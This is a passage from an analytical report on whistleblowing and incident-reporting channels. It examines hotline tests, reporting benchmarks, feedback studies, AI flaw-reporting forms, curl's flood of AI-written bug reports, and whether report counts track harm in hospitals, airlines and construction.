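The evidence that reports move outside an organisation is firmer. Half of the 30 made their first report externally, and at least 83% made their last one externally. Beri and Baker note that Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2019) found the same movement in a study without the bias towards famous cases. Neither finding establishes that fear is the cause, because people also go outside when an internal report has achieved nothing. The speed and quality of the first answer therefore matter too. Whatever the reason, an internal line's count can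 fall while a regulator's rises, with no change in the number of events.

Staff who doubt that a report will lead to a fix may stop reporting minor problems first. This is a conjecture, which follows from the formula at the start of this section if every report is about equally burdensome to make. As the chance of a fix falls, only problems that matter a great deal remain worth reporting. The federal survey fits this, since respondents gave the most weight to saving lives. The pattern could reverse at a company that readily fixes small faults but refuses to delay a launch. Staff there would keep reporting small faults and stop reporting those that would require a delay.

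In the same formula, fear also suppresses minor reports first if the punishment is the same for every report. But accusing a senior executive is usually more dangerous than reporting a broken filter. If the risk to the reporter grows faster than the importance of the problem, fear suppresses the most serious reports and leaves the trivial ones. If a line receives many small complaints and no serious ones, the company could be safe, or its staff could be too afraid to report serious problems. Nobody appears to have measured which pattern is more common in AI.

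Employees with equity might wait to report until their shares vest or they leave, which would make recent periods seem to have had fewer problems than they did. This too is conjecture for AI, and older cases offer little support for it. At least 77% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied reported while still working for the organisation, and at least 67% reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. But few of them would have had as much unvested equity as a researcher at a leading AI company.

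## Whether the channel receives, answers and acts on reports

After someone sends a report, others must receive it, acknowledge it, decide who should handle it, investigate, act on the findings and tell the reporter the result. A failure at any stage can lose the report. It can also reduce later reporting, because people who hear nothing back have less reason to report again and may tell colleagues not to bother.

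Suppose 40 employees each see one reportable event a year, and anyone who gets no answer never reports again. If the company answers half of its reports, it receives 40 in the first year, 20 in the second, 10 in the third and 5 in the fourth, even though 40 events occurred every year. On a chart, the decline would look like a large improvement in safety. If the company answers 90% of reports, it still receives 29 in the fourth year. A real decline would be slower, because real employees are more patient and new ones keep arriving.

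### Whether a report can get in

The best evidence on intake comes from a field experiment by Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School. In *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), a working paper he later published as *Paper versus Practice*, Soltes tried to use the hotlines of a random sample of 250 large and mid-sized US listed companies. Since 2002, US law has required listed companies to let employees raise accounting concerns anonymously, so every company in the sample should have had a working line.

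Soltes rang each phone line and said he wanted to make an anonymous report. Once the person who answered agreed to take one, he said he would call back later. He also followed every web link, but tested email addresses only where he planned to send a full inquiry. He couldn't test 19 companies, because some put their contact details behind a staff login. Of the other 231, 49 had at least one obstacle, which is 20% of the full sample. He found 53 obstacles in all:

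| Channel | Obstacle | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web | Link to a hotline provider's general page, not the company's own | 20 |
| Web | Incomplete or non-functioning site | 13 |
| Web | Website error | 6 |
| Web | Unreliable access, conflicting links or a redirect to the wrong page | 4 |
| Email | Message bounced back | 4 |
| Email | Address accepted messages only from company accounts | 1 |
| Phone | Disconnected line, wrong number, unreliable access or a person unaware of answering the hotline | 5 |

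At one company, the employee who answered told Soltes he had the wrong number. She later used caller ID to call him back, said he had called the right number, and offered to create an "anonymous" report.

A persistent employee could have got past many of these obstacles. Soltes separately lists the kinds that effectively stop a report through that channel. Only 16 of the 53 obstacles are of these kinds, so at most 7% of the companies he tested had one. His list leaves out the 13 incomplete or non-functioning websites, which seems generous to the companies. Including them raises the maximum to 13%.

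If a company's reporting address doesn't work, the company doesn't see the failed attempts, and its count stays at zero without prompting anyone to check. Companies that appeared to have stronger financial controls were more likely to have a broken channel. Soltes suggests this may be because fewer people try to use their lines. If he is right, a broken line can go unrepaired because so few people use it. This is only a possibility, though, since company characteristics explained little of the overall variation.

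Channels that are easier to use tend to receive more reports. ASIC (2025), Australia's corporate regulator, surveyed 134 companies for its *Insights from the ASIC whistleblower questionnaire*. In every size group, companies with a dedicated reporting webpage received more reports per employee than those without one, and among companies with at least 5,000 staff the typical rate was almost twice as high. This correlation may not be causal, because a company that builds a good webpage probably also encourages reports in other ways.

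### Whether anyone answers

In the second part of the experiment, Soltes sent companies four invented inquiries in random order over two months in 2017. He used only web forms and email so that every company received the same words. In a pilot by phone, operators had written down the same story very differently. One call cut off twice, after 11 and 13 minutes, both times while the operator was looking for the PIN that would let the caller follow up.

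Each inquiry went to between 152 and 164 companies and asked for guidance:

- A city council member with influence over zoning wanted to use the company's car park for their child's school.
- Someone was holding back invoices.
- A colleague appeared in a photograph of a neo-Nazi rally.
- A manager was giving a client's work to staff who drank with the client, which disadvantaged an employee who didn't drink for religious reasons.

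Companies responded to 90% of the 638 inquiries. They closed the other 64 without a reply or did not answer within two weeks. The first reply from a person took 4.7 days on average. This is good evidence against the idea that most companies set up hotlines for show and ignore them.

The quality of the replies varied more than their speed. Of the 46 companies that gave a definite answer about the car park without asking for more details, about half said yes and half said no. Two companies referred the person worried about invoices to human resources, although the concern was possible accounting fraud.

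The two parts of the experiment give a rough limit on how many reports such faults can lose. Even if every obstacle had stopped a report, 79% of attempts would have got through and 90% of those would have received an answer, so 71% of all attempts would have been answered. Faults of this kind therefore can't explain a count near zero across a whole industry, though they can easily explain one at a single company, where a dead address loses every report sent to it.

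Soltes excluded small companies, which are less likely to have a dedicated compliance department, so his results probably overstate how well corporate hotlines work in general. AI companies' hotlines may do better or worse than the ones he tested, but nobody appears to have published a similar test of them.

### The ethical limits of false inquiries

Soltes's university decided that the study did not involve human subjects, because he was contacting firms rather than individuals. Its lawyers were more worried, since someone who knowingly makes a false statement that leads a company to spend money could be liable for fraudulent misrepresentation.

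He therefore wrote the inquiries as hypothetical questions, using words such as "suppose", and left out the details a company would need to start a costly investigation. If a form required him to say whether he was an employee, he selected the default option but added that he did not want to give his actual position. He agreed not to name the companies, and he never replied to their requests for more information.

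These precautions limited what the experiment could find. Most companies asked for more details before advising on the car park, and Soltes couldn't see how they would have used those details. An AI version would need even more care, because a convincing false report that a model had escaped could set off an emergency response. A report openly labelled as a test avoids this problem but checks only intake.

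### Sorting and investigating

A company can acknowledge every report and still investigate none of them properly. Soltes quotes an audit manager at ADT, a home security company whose hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year. According to the manager, nobody adequately investigated the actionable ones before 2014. More than seven calls over two years had pointed to the same scheme, which cost the company more than $100,000. A proper investigation of the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000. People kept reporting, so a steady volume of reports doesn't prove that a channel works either. OpenAI failed in a similar way when it responded inadequately to its own team's warning in late May, weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

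Sorting also changes the count directly. On average, the Australian companies judged that only 39% of the reports they received fell within the legal definition of whistleblowing. Most said the complaint they received most often was mistreatment at work or a personal grievance. A company that counts only reports within the definition could therefore publish a figure less than half the number it received. Whoever sorts the reports can also misjudge them. If an AI engineer complains that a manager told the team to skip a safety test, a busy administrator might file it as a dispute with the manager, much as two companies did with the invoices.

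NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* has the largest set of benchmarks, covering 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX sells hotlines and report-management software, so it has a commercial interest in presenting high volumes as healthy. The Australian survey is smaller and relies on companies' own answers, but its publisher has no such commercial interest.

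| Measure | NAVEX | ASIC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to close a case or complete an investigation | 28 days (median) | 49 days (average) |
| Substantiation rate | 44% (median) | 24% (average) |
| Share of reports that are anonymous | 55% (median) | Over half (average) |
| Anonymous reporters who returned to the system at least once | 31% (median) | No figure |

The two substantiation rates differ partly because the sources calculate them differently. NAVEX counts partly true reports as substantiated and leaves out cases that closed for lack of information, while ASIC considers only reports within the legal definition. Suppose a company receives 100 allegations, confirms 30, rejects 40 and can't resolve 30 for lack of information. Its rate is 43% by NAVEX's method but 30% if it divides by all 100.

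NAVEX also excludes organisations that received fewer than 10 reports in the year. Its benchmarks therefore describe channels that people already use, and the figures for a company with two reports may not resemble them.

The median time to close a case rose from 21 days in 2024 to 28 in 2025. NAVEX suggests that higher volumes, more complex cases and new AI tools may all have contributed, but its data can't show which did. Closing cases faster isn't always better, because a company can do it by dismissing reports without much investigation. The four Australian companies that took less than three weeks on average substantiated only 15% of their reports, while the averages for slower groups ranged from 26% to 33%. Such dismissals could explain the difference, but four companies is a very small sample, and their cases may have been simple.

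Some cases that look closed may still be open. In 2025, organisations closed between 15% and 25% of reports in each broad category on the day they arrived. NAVEX warns that many such cases have only moved to another department, where the people who run the channel can no longer follow them. If that department does nothing, the records still show the case as resolved within a day.

Organisations took no action in 13.7% of substantiated cases overall, and in 35.9% of those at organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees. Taking no action may be reasonable for some minor matters, but a reporter who was right and saw nothing change has direct evidence that reporting is futile.

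### What reporters must hear, and whether they hear it

European and Californian law both require companies to keep whistleblowers informed, but on different schedules. Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, a company must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. The feedback must cover what the company has done or plans to do, and why. Public authorities that receive reports have the same deadlines, but can take up to six months to give feedback in justified cases. California's SB 53 requires monthly updates but sets no separate deadline for acknowledging a report.

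Someone who reports under the European rules could therefore hear nothing between the first week and the end of the third month, a long time compared with the 28 days a typical NAVEX customer takes to close a case. Monthly updates make a reporter less likely to conclude that nobody cares, though a company could comply by saying only that the investigation continues.

Neither schedule helps if the reporter never sees the message. A company usually can't contact anonymous reporters directly, so they have to log back in with a PIN or password to read its questions and updates. In the typical organisation in NAVEX's data, 69% of them never did. Since 55% of reports are anonymous, this suggests that the company had no way to tell the reporter anything in roughly 38% of cases. That estimate is rough because it multiplies two separate medians.

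Missing follow-up also hampers investigators, who often need more details. Organisations substantiated 34% of anonymous reports and 50% of named ones. People who give their names may have better evidence to begin with, so missing follow-up may explain only part of the gap. Four companies in Soltes's sample took reports on an answering machine or through an answering service, so they had no way to question anonymous callers.

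This is one reason some companies discourage anonymity. In Soltes's sample, 33 of the 250 companies did so in their codes of conduct, for instance by warning that anonymous reports might be impossible to investigate. The warning is partly true, but it puts off people who fear retaliation. The estimated probability that a company included such a warning rose from 10% for those with one recent legal violation to 17% for those with three.

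### Whether feedback brings in more reports

*Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (Evans et al., 2006) surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses at six South Australian hospitals. Lack of feedback was the barrier to reporting that both groups named most often, cited by 58% of doctors and 62% of nurses. These figures show what staff believe stops them from reporting, but feedback might not lead them to report more often.

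A later study by Evans and colleagues (2007), *Evaluation of an intervention aimed at improving voluntary incident reporting in hospitals*, comes closer to testing that. Some hospital units received a package of better feedback, training, simpler ways to report and changes in how the hospitals managed reports, while others carried on as before. Reporting rose significantly more in the units with the package, by about 60 reports per 10,000 days of inpatient care. The researchers did not assign units at random, but the study is still fairly good evidence that fixing a channel raises its volume. It can't show how much of the rise came from feedback, because the changes were introduced together.

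The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator, sends reporters a receipt and publishes lessons from their reports in a monthly bulletin. Pilots who report also gain some protection from penalties for unintentional violations, so they have a strong reason to report even if they never read the bulletin. The system's experience therefore doesn't settle whether feedback encourages reporting.

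The evidence from companies is only correlational. ASIC found that larger companies with a way to exchange messages with anonymous reporters, including updates on their cases, had higher reporting rates. Overall, feedback probably increases reporting, but the evidence doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much. An AI company could measure the effect by sending detailed feedback to reporters from a randomly chosen half of its teams, then comparing later reports from the two halves. With only a handful of reports a year, it would need a long time to detect a difference, so a vendor portal with thousands of users would be a better place to run the test.

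### What outside researchers face

People outside a company have to find the right form before they can report a flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI. Four belonged to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the rest to security organisations and public incident databases. The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025.

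Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know the reporting options existed, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic, or couldn't tell which one applied. Developers often have two or three separate email addresses for different kinds of problem. Longpre and colleagues think this confusion helps explain why many people post jailbreaks on social media instead, which leaves those discoveries out of the company's count of reports.

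The forms also restrict what people can report. Three of the four company forms accept only security vulnerabilities, and the fourth, which covers content from OpenAI's models, accepts safety incidents. A dangerous tendency in a model that is not a security flaw and has not yet hurt anyone might fit none of these forms. Only 3 of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, and Anthropic's is the only company form among them.

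OpenAI's bug bounty form has 4 required fields, while the form from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has 18 to 20. Short forms bring in more reports but often leave out details an engineer needs to reproduce the flaw, such as the model version and whether the person used it through a website or another company's product. If the engineer can't reproduce the flaw, the company may close a valid report.

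Some flaws affect many companies' models, and a company that receives a report doesn't pass it on to the others by default. A researcher who finds such a flaw therefore has to fill in a different form for each company. If the researcher gives up after reporting to two of five companies, the other three have no report of the flaw in their models.

Longpre and colleagues built a system, FLARE-AI, to deal with this. It asks a few questions to classify the problem, shows only the relevant fields and can send one report to several developers and databases. If many people use it, report counts will rise at every recipient even if the number of flaws does not. Anyone adding up reports across companies would have to remove the duplicates.

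Legal risk can stop a report before anyone submits it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argued that AI companies' terms of service discourage good-faith safety testing, because some researchers fear account suspension or legal action. Companies have a reason for strict terms, since testing a model's safeguards can look just like trying to misuse it. But a researcher who had to break the terms to find a flaw would be admitting this in the report. The paper proposed that companies promise not to punish research that follows agreed rules.

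It is harder to say how well AI companies treat the reports they receive. The comparison of the 12 systems covers the design of the forms, not the speed or quality of the replies. No one seems to have run an equivalent of the second half of Soltes's experiment on AI companies.

### When too many reports arrive

A channel can also fail because it receives more reports than anyone can read. The best-documented case is curl, a free program that much other software uses to transfer data over the internet. A small team maintains curl, and until early 2026 the project paid people who found security flaws in it.

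During 2025, people began sending the curl software project large numbers of AI-written reports, many of them about flaws that did not exist. The share of reports that proved to be real vulnerabilities fell from about 15% to under 5%, according to the blog of Pinggy, a software company. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but LWN, a Linux news site, reports that they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Users he banned could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

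The poor reports then largely disappeared. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back to 15–16%, while reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025. Ending the payments probably helped, since people could no longer submit a worthless report in the hope of being paid. But AI tools had also become much better at finding real flaws, and we can't tell from this case how much each change contributed.

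Report volume grew steadily from 2024 to spring 2026, but volume alone would not have shown that the channel became less useful in 2025. Roughly, for every 100 reports in 2024, of which about 15 were real, there were more than 200 in 2025, of which perhaps 10 were real. By spring 2026 there were 400 to 500, of which 60 to 80 were real.

When a channel receives more reports than its team can read, good ones go unread. If a team can read 50 reports a week and 200 arrive in no particular order, a good report has a 25% chance of being read that week. If it isn't read, its sender hears nothing and may not try again.

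Good reports can overwhelm a team too. By May 2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day, most of them long and detailed. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg saying that he was working more than ever before. The project then announced that it would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August. Stenberg's posts from the spring suggest that the number of credible reports had become a bigger burden than the worthless ones, although Pinggy presents the pause as another step in the fight against worthless reports. At the rate in May, more than 30 reports would have arrived during the pause. A chart of monthly reports would show a gap in July that had nothing to do with the safety of the software.

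AI incident channels could face the same problem, especially those open to the public. Cal OES has no duty to review reports from the public, so if people started sending it thousands of machine-written complaints, the easiest response would be to read fewer public reports. The annual summary would then omit any real incidents described in the unread ones.

### What ratings of AI companies measure

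Several organisations rate AI companies' safety arrangements, but they mostly assess documents. The Future of Life Institute's index gave credit for publishing a whistleblowing policy, which doesn't show that anyone responds to reports. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, including some on governance and risk culture. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Stelling and colleagues state that written commitments may not reflect what companies do, and that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

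A company could therefore score low because it writes little about how it handles reports, even if it handles them well, or score high while its reporting line is disconnected. All the companies in Soltes's sample were legally required to provide an anonymous channel, yet a fifth of them had an obstacle that he could find from outside the company.

Written policies matter when they commit a company to check itself. Internal auditors could follow a sample of reports from arrival to outcome, using case files that outsiders would not see. Seven of the 12 AI companies scored zero for involving internal audit in their frameworks.

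## Do organisations with more reports have more harm?

Managers and safety officials interpret high report volumes in opposite ways. Compliance officers told Stubben and Welch (2018) that many US leadership teams had a "goal" of receiving no reports. England's patient safety agency, the NPSA, told hospitals in 2009 that organisations with high and consistent reporting were more likely to show other signs of a strong safety culture.

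A higher report count can mean more harm or more complete reporting, because the count depends on both the event rate and the reporting probability. A company that has 10 events and reports half of them has 5 reports. One that has 20 events and reports a tenth of them has 2, so the company with more harm looks better. But if both report 90% of events, the counts are 9 and 18, and the ranking is correct. How well counts track harm depends on whether organisations differ more in how much goes wrong or in how readily people report it.

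### Internal reports and lawsuits

The largest study, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), covers nearly two million internal reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies. The hotline vendor NAVEX supplied the data, which included the type of allegation and the outcome of each review but not the reporters' written accounts.

Stubben and Welch measured how actively a company used its reporting system by how many reports it received, how much information each one contained and how often managers opened them. A company that collected hundreds of reports but left them unread would score high on the first measure and low on the last.

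Companies varied widely in how much they used their systems. Younger, less profitable and faster-growing companies used them less. So did companies whose rules shielded managers from shareholders, and those with more discretionary accruals, which are accounting estimates that managers can use to make profits look better. Larger companies tended to use their systems less per employee.

The most quoted results come from a 2018 version of the study, which covered just over 900 companies. Stubben and Welch summarised it in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. An increase of one standard deviation in use of the internal reporting system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in total settlements over the following three years. Over one year, the figures were 3.9% and 8.9%. If use follows a bell curve,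 a company one standard deviation above the average uses its system more than about five-sixths of the others do.

These percentages are best attributed to the 2018 version, because Stubben and Welch enlarged the sample and added government fines for the 2020 publication. The 2020 abstract gives no percentages, but it reports a result in the same direction, with companies that had more reports having fewer and smaller fines and material lawsuits. The percentages also changed slightly between drafts. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* quotes 3.8% and 9.1% for the one-year results.

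Companies with more reports tend to have slightly fewer lawsuits. If an average company has 10 pending lawsuits, one with much more active reporting would have about 9.3. That difference is too small to reliably predict which of two companies would be sued more often by comparing their report counts.

Companies with more reports may also have fewer lawsuits because well-run companies both invite reports and avoid lawsuits, even if the reports themselves prevent nothing. Measuring lawsuits in later years doesn't rule this out, because a well-run company will probably still be well run three years later. Stubben and Welch argue that if serious problems drove both reports and lawsuits, companies with more reports would have more lawsuits, and they found the opposite. That is a good argument against treating a high report count as a warning, but it doesn't show that encouraging more reports would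 reduce lawsuits.

NAVEX's commercial interest is a bigger worry for how people hear about the results than for the study itself, since the data on government fines came from a separate organisation, Good Jobs First. Radical Compliance's *Holy Grail* (2018), whose author discloses that NAVEX paid for a separate paper promoting the research, lists fewer complaints to outside regulators among the findings. But Stubben and Welch found no association between internal reporting and outside complaints.

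External reports seem to be a worse sign than internal ones. Stubben and Welch cite research by Robert Bowen, Andrew Call and Shiva Rajgopal, who found that companies with more external whistleblowing later had more lawsuits and worse performance. The same complaint could therefore be a mildly good sign if made to an internal line but a bad one if made to a regulator, perhaps because the employee had already tried the internal line.

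### Hospitals

The idea that good teams report more draws heavily on Amy Edmondson's study of medication errors in eight hospital units, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She expected units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer errors, but they had higher recorded error rates. An observer who didn't know those rates found that staff in the units with high rates talked more openly about mistakes. Openness is a plausible explanation for the higher rates, but the sample was very small and the error counts partly depended on staff revealing errors. The study can't show whether the more open units made fewer errors.

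A much larger test was later possible in England because hospital staff there reported safety incidents to one national system. Hutchinson, Young and colleagues (2009), in *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data*, examined all acute hospitals over 18 months. Hospitals with higher reporting rates had better safety culture scores in the staff survey and better risk-management ratings from the body that handled negligence claims. A smaller share of their reports were of slips, trips and falls, so their staff were apparently reporting more of everything else. But reporting rates had no apparent association with mortality adjusted for patient mix.

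The NPSA based its advice on results like these, but they are partly circular. The survey results that were associated with high reporting included staff's views on incident reporting itself. A hospital where staff say management encourages reports should have more reports, whether or not its patients are safer.

Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, returned to the question when reporting was far more common. Staff at acute hospitals filed 66,931 reports in the system's first years, 2003 to 2005. By 2013 they were filing more than a million a year, mainly because the system had spread and staff had become used to it. For 2011, Howell and colleagues correlated hospitals' reporting rates with other measures, where 1 or −1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 would be none.

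| Measure | Correlation with a hospital's reporting rate | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjusted mortality | −0.01 | No |
| Patients' overall rating | 0.09 | No |
| Litigation claims per bed | −0.15 | No |
| Staff saw an incident in the past month | 0.09 | No |
| Staff reported an incident in the past month | 0.18 | Yes |
| Staff say the hospital encourages reporting | 0.26 | Yes |
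| Staff say the hospital punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 | Yes |

These figures don't support the abstract's statement that hospitals with more reports had significantly fewer litigation claims. The evidence for a link became weaker still when Howell and colleagues adjusted for staffing and other hospital characteristics.

The staff survey is more revealing. Reporting rates rose with the share of staff who had reported an incident, but hardly at all with the share who had seen one. We would expect this if hospitals differ more in willingness to report than in how much goes wrong. The evidence isn't conclusive, because staff in a careful hospital may also notice more. The correlations are weak, and even encouragement to report explains only about 7% of the variation in reporting rates.

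A weak link between reporting and safety culture could easily produce no visible link between reporting and deaths. In *Systematic review: Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute-care hospitals*, the only study that examined mortality found 8% lower odds of death where safety culture was more positive. If reporting had a correlation of 0.26 with culture, culture had a correlation of 0.2 with survival, and nothing else connected reporting with survival, the correlation between reporting and survival would be about 0.05. With 148 hospitals, a correlation has to reach about 0.16 to be statistically significant. The null results therefore rule out a strong relationship in either direction, but not a weak one.

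Reports of actual harm followed a different pattern from total reports. Hospitals with more litigation claims per bed had higher rates of reported harm, and those with higher mortality reported slightly more deaths. Howell and colleagues suggest that staff may document harm more carefully when they expect a claim, so this could explain part of the link with litigation. Even so, the number of harmful incidents reported seems to be a better guide to harm than the total number of reports. About 70% of the reports over the decade described no harm, enough to hide the pattern among harmful incidents when all reports are counted together.

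### Airlines

Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang made a similar comparison for large US airlines in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). For each airline, they calculated a passenger's chance of being killed on a randomly chosen flight by adding up the proportion of passengers killed on each flight and dividing by the number of flights. A crash that killed a fifth of the passengers, for example, counted as 0.2.

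Barnett and Wang then compared this risk of death with the airlines' rates of non-fatal events between January 1990 and March 1996. The correlation was −0.10 for incidents, −0.29 for accidents and −0.34 for serious accidents, so airlines with higher rates of non-fatal events had, if anything, a lower risk of death. They concluded that non-fatal events do not help measure current safety performance, though they thought investigators should still learn from each one.

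This pattern doesn't fit well with the explanation that safe airlines report more. A pilot can keep quiet about a minor incident much more easily than an airline can hide a badly damaged aircraft. If willingness to report explained the negative correlations, they should be strongest for minor incidents, but they were weakest there.

Chance is a better explanation. The seven long-established national carriers and their predecessors had only 15 fatal accidents in 44.7 million flights between 1987 and 1996, and Barnett and Wang found no statistically significant difference in risk among them. USAir's risk was about five times that of the others in that decade, but about a fifth of theirs in the previous one. If the differences in deaths are mostly luck, nothing will reliably correlate with them. With ten airlines, for example, a correlation would have to reach about 0.63 to be statistically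 significant.

Barnett and Wang note that major US airlines reported twice as many incidents and accidents per flight in the mid-1980s as in the early 1970s, while passengers' risk of death fell by two thirds. Better reporting, or better aircraft that let more passengers survive, could explain why reports rose while the risk of death fell. Either way, for more than a decade, anyone who used the number of reports to measure danger to passengers would have thought it was rising when it was falling.

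### Injuries at work

Construction provides a clearer contrast, because almost every death at work becomes known but a worker can treat a cut hand at home. ISHN's *Construction fatality report yields surprising results* (2012) describes a study by RAND, a US research organisation, in which states that reported fewer non-fatal construction injuries tended to have higher rates of fatal ones. It is hard to see how the same site practices could prevent minor injuries but cause deaths, so under-reporting of minor injuries in the more dangerous states is a more plausible explanation, although states also differ in the kind of building they do.

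In *Accidents and Fatal Accidents* (1998), Antti Saloniemi and Hanna Oksanen reported a similar pattern in Finnish construction, where years with fewer recorded accidents tended to have higher death rates. A comparison of years in one country is weaker evidence than it looks, because a few annual figures can move in opposite directions for unrelated reasons, such as a building boom or a change in insurance rules.

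Tahira Probst and colleagues came closer to measuring the mechanism in *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (2008). They compared the official injury logs of 38 US construction contractors with insurance records, and surveyed workers about how seriously each contractor took safety. Contractors with a poor safety climate left out 81% of the injuries they should have logged, compared with 47% for those with a good climate. In other words, the poor group logged 19 of every 100 injuries and the good group logged 53. A contractor with a poor climate could therefore have two and a half times as many injuries as one with a good climate and still show a lower official rate.

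### Cases where the count followed the harm

Finnish construction also provides a case in which more reports probably did mean more harm. *Construction industry seeks ways to reverse worsening accident rate* (Artto, 2002) reported that the industry's safety record had worsened every year since 1996. The industry accepted that the rising numbers reflected worsening safety, and partly blamed the division of projects among many small firms, which made sites harder to manage. The article appeared on a trade union website, and unions have reason to criticise subcontracting. But accident rates in other Finnish industries were generally falling at the time. A general improvement in reporting would have pushed those rates up too, so conditions on building sites probably had become worse.

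Some declines in reported injuries reflect real improvements. Construction Industry RT, the Finnish employers' association, describes a period in which serious accidents, falls, and eye and finger injuries decreased the most. If workers had only become less willing to report, reports of minor injuries should have dropped more than reports of serious ones. The association has an interest in good news, but serious injuries are difficult to hide.

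Finland's data collection makes both readings more credible. According to Construction Industry RT's *In a coffee table discussion, Janne Sysi-Aho explains why statistics lie* (2024), the insurance system records all occupational accidents, which is rare internationally. Injured employees have to report the injury if they want the insurer to pay. The interviewee, an analyst who works on the accident database, warns against direct comparisons with other countries because Finland will look more dangerous than a country that leaves many accidents unrecorded.

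Self-employed people in Finland are outside that arrangement. Accident insurance is voluntary for them, and around 40% have it. Statistics Finland's *Wage and salary earners' accidents at work* (2010) therefore cautions that the number of accidents recorded among the self-employed may also reflect how many of them have insurance. For employees, it treats a 14% fall in the accident rate between 1998 and 2004 as a fall in risk.

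### What decides which pattern appears

Severity has the biggest effect on whether report counts reflect harm. Organisations record nearly all deaths, so differences in their recorded deaths mostly reflect differences in actual deaths. But one organisation may record 5% of minor events and another 50%, and that tenfold difference in reporting outweighs a twofold difference in safety.

Severity affects how closely report counts track harm largely because severe events tend to be hard to conceal, but some can be hidden. Accounting fraud can destroy a company yet stay hidden for years, while a minor road accident with a witness is difficult to deny. Counts track harm more closely when an outsider, such as a hospital or an insurer, would hear about the event anyway.

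The consequences of reporting, and who bears them, also matter. An injured Finnish employee gains money by reporting. A nurse at a hospital that punishes people involved in incidents risks a penalty and gets nothing in return. For a contractor that competes for work on its injury rate, each recorded injury could lose it business. When reporting leads to penalties or lost business, the organisations with the most to hide have the strongest reason to report little, so low counts can be a bad sign.

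Rewarding high report counts can also make them misleading. England's hospital regulator used reporting rates when it assessed hospitals. A hospital that knows a high rate looks good can ask staff to report trivial problems, which would raise its count without making patients safer.

### How many reports organisations usually receive

The usual measure is reports per 100 employees. NAVEX gives a median of 1.65 for 2025, the highest it has recorded, up from 1.57 in 2024. The middle half of organisations received between 0.71 and 4.36, and the middle 80% between 0.3 and 13.6. An organisation at the top of that wider range receives about 45 times as many reports per head as one at the bottom, but it is unlikely to have 45 times as much misconduct.

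Organisations differ in what they count, which explains some of this. The median is 2.36 for those that record every report they learn of, including conversations with managers, and 1.06 for those that record only web forms and hotline calls. The median also varies by region. ASIC quotes NAVEX medians for 2024 of 2.56 in North America and 0.81 in Europe.

Small organisations appear to receive far more reports per 100 employees. The median is 3.27 for those with fewer than 2,500 employees and roughly 1.0 to 1.24 in every larger group. Much of this difference could arise because NAVEX only includes organisations with at least 10 reports a year. To be included, a company with 500 employees needs at least 2 reports per 100 employees, which is above the overall median, while a company with 50,000 needs only 0.02.

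ASIC's Australian survey includes companies with no reports, and its median is just 0.22. The mean, 0.65, is about three times the median because 10% of the companies received nearly 74% of the reports. Of the 134 companies, 30 had received none in a year, including 6 with more than 2,500 employees. ASIC tells companies with few or no reports to question whether staff know and trust the programme, but accepts that a company may also have none because it settles problems early or has few to report.

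The median also varied widely by industry, from 1.41 for mining companies to 0.34 for professional, scientific and technical firms, 0.12 for health and social care and 0.05 for manufacturers. Mining is dangerous, but mining companies also had the best reporting arrangements in the survey, so either could explain their high median. Good arrangements alone don't explain the differences between industries, since manufacturers scored well on them and still received very few reports. Each of these industries had only 9 to 11 companies in the survey, so a different sample could give quite different medians.

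### What the benchmarks predict for an AI company

Take an AI company with 3,000 employees, an invented figure. Multiplying each rate by 30 gives the number of reports it would receive in a year:

| Benchmark | Reports per 100 employees | Reports a year at the AI company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NAVEX, median | 1.65 | 50 |
| NAVEX, middle half | 0.71–4.36 | 21–131 |
| NAVEX, middle 80% | 0.3–13.6 | 9–408 |
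| NAVEX, web and hotline only, median | 1.06 | 32 |
| ASIC, professional, scientific and technical firms, median | 0.34 | 10 |
| ASIC, all companies, median | 0.22 | 7 |

A company that received two reports in a year would be far below what is typical among NAVEX's customers, but it would hardly stand out in Australia. Companies there with 2,500 to 4,999 employees and no dedicated reporting webpage had a median of 0.06 reports per 100 employees, or about two a year. Whether two reports looks alarming therefore depends largely on the benchmark. NAVEX's is the better comparison for a US company with a bought-in hotline, and ASIC's Australian benchmark is better for estimating what companies in general receive.

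Even a normal total would give almost no information about AI safety. In NAVEX's data, 47.8% of reports concern workplace conduct, such as rudeness, discrimination and harassment, and 0.69% concern the quality and safety of products. At those rates, the company with 50 reports a year would get about 24 on workplace conduct each year and about one on product safety every three years. It would have no product safety report in about 71% of years. If fear or a fault in the system stopped all product safety reports, nobody could tell from the total.

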